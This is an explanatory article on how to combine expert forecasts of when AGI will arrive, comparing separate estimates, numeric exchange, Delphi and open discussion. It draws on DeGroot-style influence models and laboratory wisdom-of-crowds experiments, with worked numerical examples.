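# Numeric Exchange or Open Discussion: How Best to Combine Expert Forecasts of AI Timelines

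## The formats and the forecasts they combine

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a defined milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can do. No accepted theory predicts the date, so people who need one for planning ask experts, and the experts disagree by decades. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for a similar milestone.

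An organiser who wants a single figure from a dozen AI experts can easily average their answers. It is harder to decide how much contact to allow before the experts give their final answers, because they can correct each other's mistakes but can also spread them. The organiser can keep the experts apart, let them see one another's numbers, or let them talk.

### Three formats

When the experts work separately, each submits a first estimate, which is a forecast made before learning what others in the group think. The organiser combines these into an aggregate, a single figure that represents the group, and nobody revises their estimate. Most surveys work this way. The drawback is that a panellist who has misread the question, or missed a result that everybody else knows about, never finds out.

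In numeric exchange, experts see each other's forecasts, or a summary of them, and may then revise their own. An expert who forecast 2060 and learns that most of the group gave dates before 2035 has a reason to reconsider, but has to guess why they chose those dates.

In open discussion, people talk or write freely to each other before giving a final estimate, as in an ordinary committee meeting. Its main advantage is that people can share facts and arguments as well as numbers, but the way groups behave weakens this advantage. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on freely interacting groups and reports that members tend to follow whoever is most dominant or dogmatic. They also tend to discuss information they already share, so an expert with unusual evidence may never mention it.

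### Delphi

Delphi, a procedure of repeated anonymous rounds with feedback between them, is the best-known attempt to get the benefits of contact between experts without a meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and secrecy delayed publication for about ten years. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the method's aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

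Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet attack would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, adds that they answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals, and that the researchers interviewed each expert after two of these, first to reconstruct the reasoning and later to clear up ambiguities. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from 167 to 360. The final agreement is impressive, but no attack ever tested whether the estimates were accurate.

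Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, ties each of Delphi's three standard features to a fault of face-to-face meetings. Anonymity counters the influence of dominant individuals. Groups tend to adopt the opinion of whoever talks most, even though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback, in which the organiser passes on only a summary of the previous round, cuts out what Dalkey calls noise, the large part of a discussion that serves personal and group interests rather than the problem. Computing the group's answer from the individual ones eases the pressure to conform, because participants don't have to agree and a spread of opinion can survive to the end.

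A full Delphi takes some time. Brown walks through one with the question of how many people would be alive in the year 2000:

1. Each expert gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question.
2. The organiser sends back the middle estimate and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. The experts revise if they wish and give reasons, such as wider birth control for a low figure or falling death rates for a high one.
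3. The experts read a summary of the reasons for high and low figures and criticise the ones that fail to convince them.
4. They read the counter-arguments and give a final estimate, and the middle one becomes the group's answer.

Delphi's place among the three formats depends on what the organiser feeds back to participants. A Delphi that returns only numbers is numeric exchange. One that also returns written reasons lies somewhere between numeric exchange and open discussion, since participants see each other's arguments but are mostly shielded from the influence of rank and personality. Bolger and colleagues note that practice varies on this point, which matters when reading claims that Delphi does or doesn't work. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaire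 methods to replace it.

### Why averaging works, and where it stops

All three formats usually end with some kind of average, so it is worth seeing what an average can do. Think of each expert's date as the true date plus two errors. One is private to that expert: a misremembered figure, a pessimistic temperament. The other is common to the whole panel, perhaps because everybody has read the same influential report. In symbols, expert *i* answers

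x_i = θ + b + e_i

where θ is the true date, b the shared error and e_i the private one. The mean of n such answers is θ + b plus the average of the private errors. If the private errors are independent of each other, centre on zero and have a typical size σ, their average has a typical size of only σ/√n. Private errors of about twelve years shrink to four years with nine experts and to two years with thirty-six.

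Averaging does not shrink the shared error b. If everyone is ten years too early for the same reason, the average of thirty-six experts' forecasts will also be about ten years too early. Bolger and colleagues warn that averaging similarly biased judgments reinforces the bias, and that the apparent consensus may make people more confident in it. Keeping the experts apart stops them from influencing each other during the exercise, but it doesn't remove the shared error, because they have been reading each other's work for years.

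Even when experts share some error, the error of their mean forecast can never exceed the average of their individual errors, as Dalkey points out. The two are equal when every forecast errs on the same side of the truth, and the mean does better when forecasts err on opposite sides, because those errors offset each other. An organiser who cannot tell which expert is best therefore does at least as well on average by using the mean as by picking one expert at random. The mean may still do worse than the best expert on the panel.

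How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error is private to each forecaster rather than shared. Dalkey drew random groups of different sizes from students' answers to factual questions and found that the typical group error kept falling up to groups of 29, the largest size in the experiments. But the errors were larger than they would have been if the answers had just been scattered around the truth, so part of the error was shared and a bigger group would not have removed it.

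### Mean and median

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five experts answer 2029, 2031, 2033, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2033 and the mean is 2046.6, which is later than four of the five answers. If the last expert changes 2100 to 2200, the mean moves twenty years later and the median does not change. If that expert answers "never", the mean cannot be calculated.

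Technology forecasts often look like this example, with most answers fairly early and a long tail of late ones. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, ran the first big Delphi on the long-term future, with 82 respondents in six panels. For an event with a median date of 2000, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 1988 to 2024, extending twice as far after the median as before it. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, described the median as the most useful summary tried up to then, and it has remained a common choice for dates. But the theory that predicts when discussion helps is mostly about the mean, and a change that improves one can leave the other untouched or make it worse. Any claim that a format "improved the group's forecast" therefore needs to specify whether it improved the median or the mean.

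### Asking for a date or for a probability

An organiser can ask forecasters for the year by which AGI reaches a given probability, such as 50% (a date question), or for the probability of AGI by a given year, such as 2035 (a probability question). A forecaster with a complete view of the timeline could answer both, since both answers are points on one curve showing the probability of AGI rising over time.

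Gordon and Helmer used both. They first asked panellists to distribute probability over a series of periods, with "later than 2013" and "never" among the options, and calculated from each reply the year by which the event was as likely as not to have happened. Later they asked directly for the years by which panellists were 50% and 90% confident it would happen. The 90% year was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, so an event with even odds of happening within ten years would reach 90% only after about eighteen. A forecast of "AGI in 2036" with no stated probability could therefore be a 50% year or a 90% year, and two experts who appear to disagree may be reporting different points on similar probability distributions.

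Whether experts are asked for a date or a probability also affects the average. One extreme date can shift the mean date by any amount, but a probability must lie between 0 and 100%, so one expert in a panel of ten can shift the mean probability by at most ten percentage points. Averaging dates and averaging probabilities can also produce different forecasts. If one expert is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2050, their mean date is 2040, a year both rule out. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance each to 2030 and 2050, which represents their beliefs much more fairly.

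Neither format fixes a vaguely defined milestone. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every *task* better or more cheaply than people, but only a 20% chance of automating all *occupations* by 2079. 80,000 Hours points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks, so it is hard to see what could justify such a large gap. An organiser who lets panellists use their own definitions may be averaging answers to different questions.

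### Judging accuracy without the answer

When a panel on AGI meets, nobody knows the true date, so the organiser can see whether the experts' forecasts converged but not whether they became more accurate. Dalkey acknowledged in 1967 that, for questions that cannot be checked, "all we can say is that opinions do converge".

An early forecast about machine intelligence shows that a panel can move closer to agreement while becoming less accurate. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to take standard IQ tests, with questions printed in English, and score above 150. In the third questionnaire, the median was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, the median was 1990 and the middle half had narrowed to 1984–2000. No machine could do this in 2000, so the later dates that the panel dropped were the better ones. Some of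 the narrowing may be due to changes between the two rounds, when the researchers added an explanation of what "comprehends" meant and the membership of the panels changed. The researchers also conceded that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

Researchers who want to compare formats therefore need questions with known answers, and they have traditionally used almanac questions. Dalkey, for example, asked students how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students did not know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the experimenters could score exactly. Unlike these quantities, the date of AGI depends on inventions and decisions that have yet to happen.

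Short-range questions about AI resemble AGI forecasting more closely. In 2022 researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python code around 2027, and a year later they expected it in 2025. 80,000 Hours judges that AI met the condition by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023, so both forecasts were too late. But they looked only a few years ahead, and people who do well or badly at that range may not do equally well at twenty years. The evidence for any format therefore comes from tasks that only partly resemble AGI forecasting, and how much it counts depends on which differences matter.

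Experiments on such tasks long gave contradictory results, with some favouring separate estimates, some numeric exchange and some open discussion. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) propose that all these results can be right. In their account, open discussion tends to concentrate influence in a few people, which helps when most first estimates lie on the same side of the group mean as the truth and hurts when most lie on the other side. Numeric exchange keeps influence more even and has a steadier effect, so which of the two does better depends on the group's first estimates.

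## What network models predict about talk and numbers

The claim that talk helps some groups and harms others comes from a simple model of how people change their minds, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. The model contains people's estimates and the weight each person gives to everyone's estimates, including their own, but no arguments or evidence.

### DeGroot's model

The model has four steps:

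1. Each person starts with a first estimate.
2. Everybody sees the estimates of some or all of the others and gives each one a weight. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.
3. Each person replaces their estimate with the weighted average.
4. They look at one another's revised estimates and average again, using the same weights.

In symbols, person *i*'s estimate after round *t* is

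x_i(t) = w_i1 x_1(t − 1) + w_i2 x_2(t − 1) + … + w_in x_n(t − 1)

where w_ij is the weight that *i* gives to *j*. Somebody who ignores *j* gives *j* a weight of zero, and somebody who never budges puts a weight of 1 on their own estimate. Committee members don't do this sum, of course. The weights are a way of describing how far each of them moves, and towards whom.

Suppose three experts estimate how many years remain until AGI. The chair's estimate is 40, and the other two give 8 and 30. In each round, the chair moves to the average of all three estimates, and each of the others moves to the average of their own estimate and the chair's. After one round the chair is at 26 and the others are at 24 and 35. After two rounds they are at 28.3, 25 and 30.5, and with more rounds they converge on 28. Their mean started at 26, so the exchange has moved it two years towards the chair's original estimate.

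The final figure is a weighted average of the three first estimates:

28 = (3/7 × 40) + (2/7 × 8) + (2/7 × 30)

The multipliers are the experts' influence. A person's influence is a sum over everyone who listens to them, including themselves, of each listener's own influence times the weight that listener gives them. People therefore gain more influence from listeners who are themselves influential. The chair has more influence than the others here simply because both of them listen to the chair and not to each other.

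Groups don't always converge. Two people who each adopt the other's estimate will swap numbers forever. But if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one person keeps some weight on their own view, the group will reach a consensus. Real panels usually stop long before that, after one or two revisions. The mean of their revised estimates is still a weighted average of the first estimates, with slightly different weights.

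In this model, the group's final figure therefore always falls within the range of the first estimates. If every expert on a panel starts with a date for AGI that is too late, the group's final date will also be too late, no matter how much each expert influences the others.

### Why nobody's influence may stay large

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when people who revise in this way will end up near the truth. The people in DeGroot's model are "naïve" because they treat everything they hear as new information, even when it is their own opinion coming back to them through a colleague.

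Golub and Jackson assume that each person's first estimate equals the truth plus an independent random error that averages zero. They call a group wise if everyone's final estimate converges to the truth as the group grows, and they prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. If someone keeps a fixed share of the influence, the same share of their error stays in the final estimates, however many people join.

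A star network, in which everybody listens to one central person and that person listens to everybody, fails the test. If the members set their weights as the three experts did, the central person's influence in a group of n is n/(3n − 2). That is 3/7 for a group of three and about 34% for a group of fifty, and it never drops below a third. At least a third of that person's private error therefore remains, and even a very large star is no more precise than the average of nine people who have never spoken to each other.

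Stars are an extreme case of a more general problem. Golub and Jackson show that it arises whenever a small set of people keeps a fixed minimum share of everyone else's attention, even if some of that attention is indirect. A handful of forecasters whom the whole field reads would be enough. In a similar model, *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) finds that a group can go from wise to unwise simply because its members start to favour popular people's opinions more strongly. How quickly a group agrees does not affect whether it ends up near the truth.

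The theorem is a weaker argument for numeric exchange, or for no contact at all, than it appears, because it describes what happens as groups become very large. In a panel of seven, each member has a seventh of the influence even under perfect equality. The theorem also assumes that the first estimates centre on the truth, and equal influence does not remove a shared error.

When first estimates centre on the truth, the mean of a large group is already nearly right, so influence can improve it little. Groups that start with a shared error have more to gain. In the simulations in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), stronger influence generally helped groups whose first average was far from the truth and hurt those that started close to it.

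### Which way the central person pulls

Becker and colleagues turn this dependence on the starting point into a rule of thumb. They imagine a group of N people in which one person has more influence than the rest, who are all equal. Let H be the central person's first estimate and L the mean of everyone else's. Before any contact, the mean is

μ_pre = H/N + (N − 1)L/N

and after discussion it is

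μ_post = CH + (1 − C)L

where C is the central person's influence. If C equals 1/N, everyone is equal and the mean stays where it was. If C equals 1, the group adopts the central person's estimate. Anywhere in between, the mean moves part of the way towards H.

Whether that helps depends first on where the truth, θ, lies. If H and θ are on opposite sides of the first mean, the group moves away from the truth and its error grows. If they are on the same side, it moves in the right direction, but it may go too far. A group that starts ten years too late can move up to twenty years earlier and still be closer to the truth than it was. If it moves further than that, it ends up worse off. So for the group to improve, the mean has to move towards the truth by less than twice its original error:

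|μ_post − μ_pre| < 2|θ − μ_pre|

A central person whose estimate is closer to the truth than the first mean can't cause an overshoot, however much influence they have. Someone whose estimate is on the same side of that mean as the truth can still cause one if the estimate is far enough from the truth and they have enough influence.

Becker and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that overshooting doesn't happen, because in experiments with star networks people moved only part of the way towards the central person. The second is that influence doesn't depend on a person's first estimate, so anybody is equally likely to end up at the centre. The chance that discussion improves the mean is then the chance that a randomly chosen member's first estimate is on the same side of the mean as the truth, which equals φ, the share of first estimates on that side. Discussion should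 usually help when φ is above 1/2 and usually hurt when it is below.

In any particular discussion, the group follows its central person, who may well belong to the minority, so this differs from majority rule. φ is only the probability that this person moves the group in the right direction.

Numeric exchange gives people far fewer ways to dominate, because nobody can talk more than the others or argue better. The main way to gain influence is to refuse to revise while everyone else does, so φ should matter less. Lacking a better starting point, Becker and colleagues assumed that numeric exchange improves the mean about half the time. On that assumption, discussion should do better than numeric exchange when φ is above 1/2 and worse when it is below. They tested this prediction in the laboratory.

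### Seven experts and two possible truths

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, write the same model in a form that is easier to calculate with:

revised mean = ω × central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × first mean

Here ω measures how centralised influence is, from 0, where everyone counts equally, to 1, where the central person decides alone. The group's mean moves a fraction ω of the way towards the central person's estimate. ω is mostly set at 1/3, the value a star network approaches as it grows. In a group of seven, that gives the central person about 43% of the total influence: a third directly, plus a seventh of the remaining two thirds. The other six have just under 10% each.

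Suppose seven experts estimate that AGI is 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 30 and 68 years away. The mean is 20 and the median is 10. The table gives the revised mean for each expert who might become central, and its error if AGI were really 12 or 25 years away.

| Central expert's estimate | Revised mean | Error if the truth is 12 (8 before discussion) | Error if the truth is 25 (5 before discussion) |
|---|---|---|---|
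| 4 | 14.7 | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| 14 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 23.3 | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| 68 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 |

If the truth is 12, it lies below the mean, as do five of the seven experts' estimates, so φ is 5/7. All five of those experts would improve the mean, as the rule predicts. The expert who said 4 would improve it the most, despite being off by eight years, because that very low estimate would help offset the very high one.

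If the truth is 25, φ is 2/7, but only one expert would improve the mean. The expert who said 30 would bring it to within two years of the truth. The expert who said 68 would move it from 20 to 36, overshooting the truth. That expert would do no harm if ω were below about 0.21, since the mean would then rise by less than ten years and stay within five years of the truth. So φ overstates the benefit of discussion when someone on the truth's side of the mean has both an extreme forecast and a lot of influence.

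An organiser can't calculate φ without knowing when AGI will arrive, but once the first estimates are in, φ has only two possible values. For these seven experts, it is 5/7 if AGI arrives in less than 20 years and 2/7 if it takes longer. To choose between them, the organiser only has to judge whether the mean is too late or too early. That is still hard, and the organiser's own view of AI timelines will inevitably influence that judgement.

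### From one group to a type of question

φ describes a single set of estimates. Almaatouq and colleagues also wanted to know which kinds of question suit centralised influence in general, before anybody has answered. They imagine drawing a whole group of first estimates at random from some distribution and picking one member at random to be central. Ω is the probability that the resulting weighted mean is closer to the truth than the ordinary mean. When Ω is above 1/2, centralised influence wins more often than equal influence.

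Heavy tails raise Ω because they make the ordinary mean much less accurate. In the group of seven, the expert who said 68 raises the mean from 12 to 20. If one of the other six becomes central, the weight on that expert's estimate falls from about 14% to under 10%. Giving one random person extra influence usually reduces the weight on extreme answers, because few people give them and the central person is unlikely to be one of those few.

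Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, the preprint of the same study, prove a version of this. Let F(x) be the chance that a single first estimate is no higher than x. Then, for any number β greater than θ/(1 − ω),

Ω ≥ F(β) × [1 − F(nβ)^(n − 1)]

The first factor is the chance that the central person's estimate is no higher than β. The second is the chance that at least one of the others estimates more than nβ, which is enough by itself to lift the group's mean above β. When both happen, the central person pulls the mean down towards the truth, and the condition on β guarantees that they can't pull it too far. With seven experts, a truth of 12 and ω at 1/3, β has to be above 18, so the formula only counts groups in which somebody says more than 126 years. The real Ω can be much higher than this minimum.

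The minimum depends on the tail of the distribution. For Pareto distributions with tails so heavy that they have no finite mean, the minimum approaches 1 as the group grows, so centralised influence almost always wins. For log-normal distributions, in which the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve, the minimum approaches 1/2 if the spread σ is greater than √(ln n/2). For a group of fifty, that threshold is about 1.4, at which roughly one estimate in six is more than four times the median. Below the threshold the formula gives no useful guarantee, and Almaatouq and colleagues rely on simulation, drawing 10,000 groups of fifty for each combination of settings.

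In those simulations, Ω is high when people overestimate or their estimates are widely spread, and low when they underestimate and the spread is narrow. Overestimation matters because most estimates in a right-skewed distribution are below the mean, so a randomly chosen central person will usually pull the mean down, which is toward the truth if the mean is too high.

A wide spread has much the same effect. In a log-normal distribution, the mean is about 13% higher than the median when σ is 0.5, but about three times the median when σ is 1.5. So a group's mean can be far too high even when its median is exactly right. Thin tails leave much less to gain. When Almaatouq and colleagues drew estimates from a normal distribution folded to remove negative values, Ω never rose above 0.6 under any settings.

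They also give a shortcut for large groups with log-normal estimates. Centralised influence should win more than half the time if the truth is below the median of the first estimates, less than half the time if it is above the mean, and about half the time in between. This is not quite right, because it ignores overshooting. If σ is only 0.3 and the truth is exactly at the median, the ordinary mean of a large group is less than 5% too high. With ω at 1/3, central people would then pull the group past the truth so often that centralised influence would win only about 37% of the time. The shortcut is more reliable when the mean is far from the truth.

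### Closer more often, but no closer on average

Both φ and Ω measure how often the group gets closer to the truth, but not how far it moves toward or away from it.

When the truth is 12, discussion improves the seven experts' mean in five of the seven cases. The five improvements total about 19 years, but so do the two losses, mostly because of the case where the expert who said 68 is central. If each expert is equally likely to be central, the expected absolute error after discussion is 8 years, the same as before.

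Squared error counts large mistakes more heavily, so that an error of 24 years is four times as bad as one of 12. The squared error of the ordinary mean is 64. After discussion the expected squared error is about 114:

64 + ω² × 448 ≈ 114

The figure 448 is the variance of the first estimates. On this measure, the organiser should keep influence equal, even though discussion would bring the group closer to the truth more often than not.

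Other measures favour discussion. Almaatouq and colleagues also consider the square root of the error, which suits somebody who cares a lot about being nearly right and not much about whether a bad forecast is wrong by 15 years or 25. By that measure, discussion lowers the expected error of the seven experts from 2.83 to 2.62. For the same experts and the same true answer, discussion is better, no different or worse depending on how the organiser scores errors.

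This result holds beyond the example. If everyone is equally likely to be central, the revised mean will on average equal the first mean, so centralisation adds randomness to the group's answer without shifting it towards the truth. Extra randomness can't reduce expected error on any measure, such as absolute or squared error, that counts each additional year of error as at least as bad as the last. It can still bring the group closer to the truth more often than not, with frequent small gains offset by rare large losses.

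The right measure depends on what the forecast is for. A government that starts preparing for AGI 24 years late may be in far more than twice as much trouble as one that starts 12 years late, which favours something like squared error. Someone who only wants the best chance of a roughly correct date might reasonably accept the gamble. If the truth were 12, an organiser who reported the median of the first estimates, 10, would be only two years off, closer than the mean would be after any of the seven discussions.

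### When influence isn't random

The weakest assumption is probably that every expert is equally likely to become central, and a small change to it can change the result. Suppose the truth is 12 and the group knows enough never to let the expert who said 68 become central, with the other six equally likely to. The expected absolute error falls from 8 years to 5.3, and the expected squared error from 64 to about 37. If that expert is instead twice as likely as each of the others to become central, perhaps because people with extreme views argue harder, the errors rise to 10 and about 172. Almaatouq and colleagues expect the benefits or harms of centralisation to become more consistent as the link between accuracy and influence gets stronger, but they leave that case to future work.

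Numeric exchange can give more accurate people more influence without any discussion. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) describes a pattern in which people with larger initial errors tend to revise more. Because the accurate people move less, the group's mean shifts towards the truth. In DeGroot's terms, the accurate people give their own estimates more weight and so have more influence. If the least accurate people are the ones who revise least, the same process makes the group less accurate.

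A newer family of models includes stubbornness directly. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person's next estimate mixes what they hear from others with their own first estimate, so disagreement can last. Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, connect the model with two types of participant familiar from Delphi experiments: "swingers", who lack strong convictions and change their estimates easily, and "holdouts", who have strong arguments for an unusual estimate and tend to keep it. They work out how stubborn each person should be to minimize the group's systematic error. If everyone errs in the same direction, all the influence should go to the least biased person, but when some estimates are too early and others too late, the right weights can cancel the errors completely.

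To use this, the organiser has to know each person's bias. Tian and colleagues suggest measuring it on similar tasks with known answers, or learning it from a shared track record. No expert has a track record on the arrival of AGI, so the organiser would have to assume that biases on short-range AI questions carry over to this one. Equal weights don't depend on that assumption, though they look cruder.

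### What the models leave out

DeGroot's model has no place for the main advantage of open discussion, which is that people can share evidence as well as numbers.

In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) model discussion as the sharing of evidence. A group chooses between two options, and the better one has more pieces of evidence in its favour. Each person starts with a random subset of the evidence and supports the option that more of it favours. The group votes, and anyone who disagrees with the result reveals the evidence they hold for their own side. Everyone adds this to what they already hold, and the group votes again.

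In one of their examples, there are five pieces of evidence for option A and four for option B, and three people hold three pieces each. Two of them have two pieces for A and one for B, so the group correctly votes for A. The third person disagrees and reveals two new pieces of evidence for B. The others now have three pieces for B and two for A, so both switch, and the group unanimously chooses the wrong option. Since nobody disagrees any more, the discussion ends and the evidence for A never comes out. This happens even though everyone is honest and nobody gives too much weight to anyone else's opinion.

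Large groups in this model tend to recover. The dissenters' evidence may again overturn a correct majority, but if enough supporters of the better option remain, they dissent in the next round and reveal what they know. Eventually nearly all the evidence is likely to be public and the group returns to the right answer. A committee of three has too few members for that second round of dissent, so it needs a rule that makes people report what they know even when they agree with the vote.

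## Laboratory experiments on one format at a time

The members of Bauer and Haret's committee exchange evidence, while the people in DeGroot's model exchange only numbers. Experimenters have mostly studied these two kinds of exchange separately, using questions whose answers they can look up. Numeric exchange is easier to control because the experimenter decides what each person sees.

### Seeing other people's numbers

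The best-known warning against numeric exchange is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers put 144 students in Zürich into groups of twelve and asked each group six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw no one else's answers for two questions, the group's mean answer for another two, and all twelve answers for the other two. They earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so they had no reason to agree just to fit in.

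The students' first estimates were right-skewed. For the number of assaults registered in Switzerland in 2006, their mean estimate was 135,051 and their median was 4,000, while the true figure was 9,272. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, while their ordinary mean is 505.

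When students saw each other's numbers, their answers converged sharply, but the group's error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues counted the answers above and below the truth and took the smaller count, which is 6 if the truth is in the middle and 0 if everybody errs in the same direction. Numeric exchange lowered this score by about one and made the students more confident. An organiser who used the spread of the final answers to measure uncertainty would have underestimated it.

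Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that the Zürich result is less bleak than it sounds, because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose AGI is 18 years away and two experts forecast 10 and 20 years. Their mean forecast, 15, has a squared error of 9, which equals their average individual squared error of 34 minus the forecasts' variance of 25. After comparing numbers, they move to 13 and 17. Both are now closer to the truth, and their average squared error has dropped to 13 and the variance to 4, but the mean is still 15. If a group converges while its mean stays equally wrong, its members must have become more accurate on average, and a later reanalysis confirmed that this had happened in Zürich. Such convergence helps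 experts who will act on their own forecasts, but not an organiser who was going to average the forecasts anyway.

The information the organiser displays can also shift the group's estimates. In Zürich, the group's error fell slightly when students saw the mean, because most of their own answers were too low and the mean, which was far too high, happened to pull them up. Showing the mean to an AGI panel with a few very late dates would similarly pull its forecasts later, which would help only if most of the panel's initial dates were too early.

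### Equal networks and stars

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the calories on a plate of food or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Of the participants, 1,040 worked in networks of 40. After giving a first estimate, they twice saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and revised their own. The other 320 also answered three times but saw nobody else's answers.

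In half the networks, everyone had the same number of links, while in the other half, the star networks, one randomly chosen person had far more links than anyone else. The table shows how the groups' errors changed, with the star networks split by whether the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth or away from it.

| | Equal network | Star, centre pulls towards truth | Star, centre pulls away |
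|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean | −10% | −43% | +19% |
| Error of the median | −12% | −48% | +32% |

Across all questions, the star networks did not reliably improve the mean or the median. Groups tended to move toward their central person's first estimate. The gap between that estimate and the group's had a correlation of 0.92 with the change in the group's mean. People who worked alone showed no significant change in their mean or median, so the gains in the equal networks did not come simply from having a second and third try.

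In the equal networks, two rounds of numeric exchange modestly reduced the error of the mean, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first estimates. If the forty people's errors had been independent, their mean would typically have been off by only about 0.16 before any exchange, so most of the error was shared. Averaging alone could not have achieved this reduction, because it does not remove shared error.

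Becker's simulations suggest that the Zürich groups were too small to reveal a gain of this size. In a 2022 review, *The network science of collective intelligence*, Centola says that researchers need networks of more than about 30 members to detect the improvement in the mean reliably. Smaller groups may benefit too, but the organiser of a twelve-person panel should not count on seeing the improvement.

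### Groups that lean the same way

People have little stake in how many calories are on a plate, but Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, asked Americans politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment changed under Barack Obama. Each group contained only Democrats or only Republicans. Chuang and Rogers (2023), in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, report that each party had sixteen groups, of which twelve exchanged numbers and four did not, and that participants earned money for accuracy.

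George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual beliefs became 35% more accurate after the exchange, although such groups might be expected to reinforce their members' biases. The two parties' beliefs also moved closer together, even though nobody had seen an answer from the other side. The 35% gain is in individual accuracy, which convergence alone can improve, as the identity above shows. Centola reports, however, that collective accuracy also improved in both parties.

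This is encouraging for AI panels whose members share an outlook, but the participants had good reason to answer correctly. Becker cautions that groups that want to stir up controversy may behave differently. An AI expert with a well-known forecast to defend may also have motives besides accuracy. Centola adds that showing political affiliations in mixed groups can increase bias and reduce accuracy. Printing each expert's employer next to their forecast may carry a similar risk.

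### How stubbornness can help

As the network models suggest, an equal network's mean should improve when accurate people move less than inaccurate ones.

Suppose AGI is 10 years away, one expert says 12 and another says 30. Both learn that their mean is 21. If the first moves a fifth of the way towards it and the second moves two-thirds of the way, they end up at 13.8 and 24, and the mean falls to 18.9. If the first moves two-thirds of the way and the second moves a fifth, they end up at 18 and 28.2, and the mean rises to 23.1. The experts see the same information in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which of them moves less.

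In the network experiment, people with larger first errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. Some of this is almost automatic, since a very wrong answer tends to be further from everyone else's and has more room to move. When Becker compared people whose answers were equally far from those they had seen, the correlation fell to 0.25. Equal networks improved more when the link between accuracy and stubbornness was stronger. In the star networks, this link made no significant difference, presumably because the central person's influence outweighed it.

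Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used the same idea to choose whose estimates to count. Using the Zürich data, they calculated what fraction of the distance to the group's answer each student had moved, on a logarithmic scale. They then removed the most easily swayed students and took the geometric mean of the remaining students' first estimates.

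The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 kilometres long. The geometric mean of the whole crowd's estimates was 302 kilometres, while that of the stubborn students' estimates was between 689 and 780 kilometres, depending on the version of the method. Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that many students imagined a roughly straight border, which would be about 288 kilometres long. Students who had thought about the border's shape would have given higher estimates and had little reason to abandon them when they saw the low ones.

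Stubborn students did better than the crowd on four of the six questions, and on the other two no distinct stubborn group emerged. The method is attractive for AGI forecasts because it needs only a first and a revised estimate from each expert, not a track record. But the evidence is thin. Madirolas and de Polavieja tried several versions of the method on a single dataset, and in some versions they chose the cut-off by looking for subgroups whose answers differed significantly from the crowd's. The stubborn students made up only about a tenth to a quarter of the total, so a panel of ten would leave the forecast to one to three people.

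### When confidence and accuracy come apart

The data only weakly support the explanation that accurate people move less because they know more and are therefore more confident. In Zürich, the students' stated confidence explained just 3% of the variation in how far they moved, and selecting the most confident students did not improve the group's estimate.

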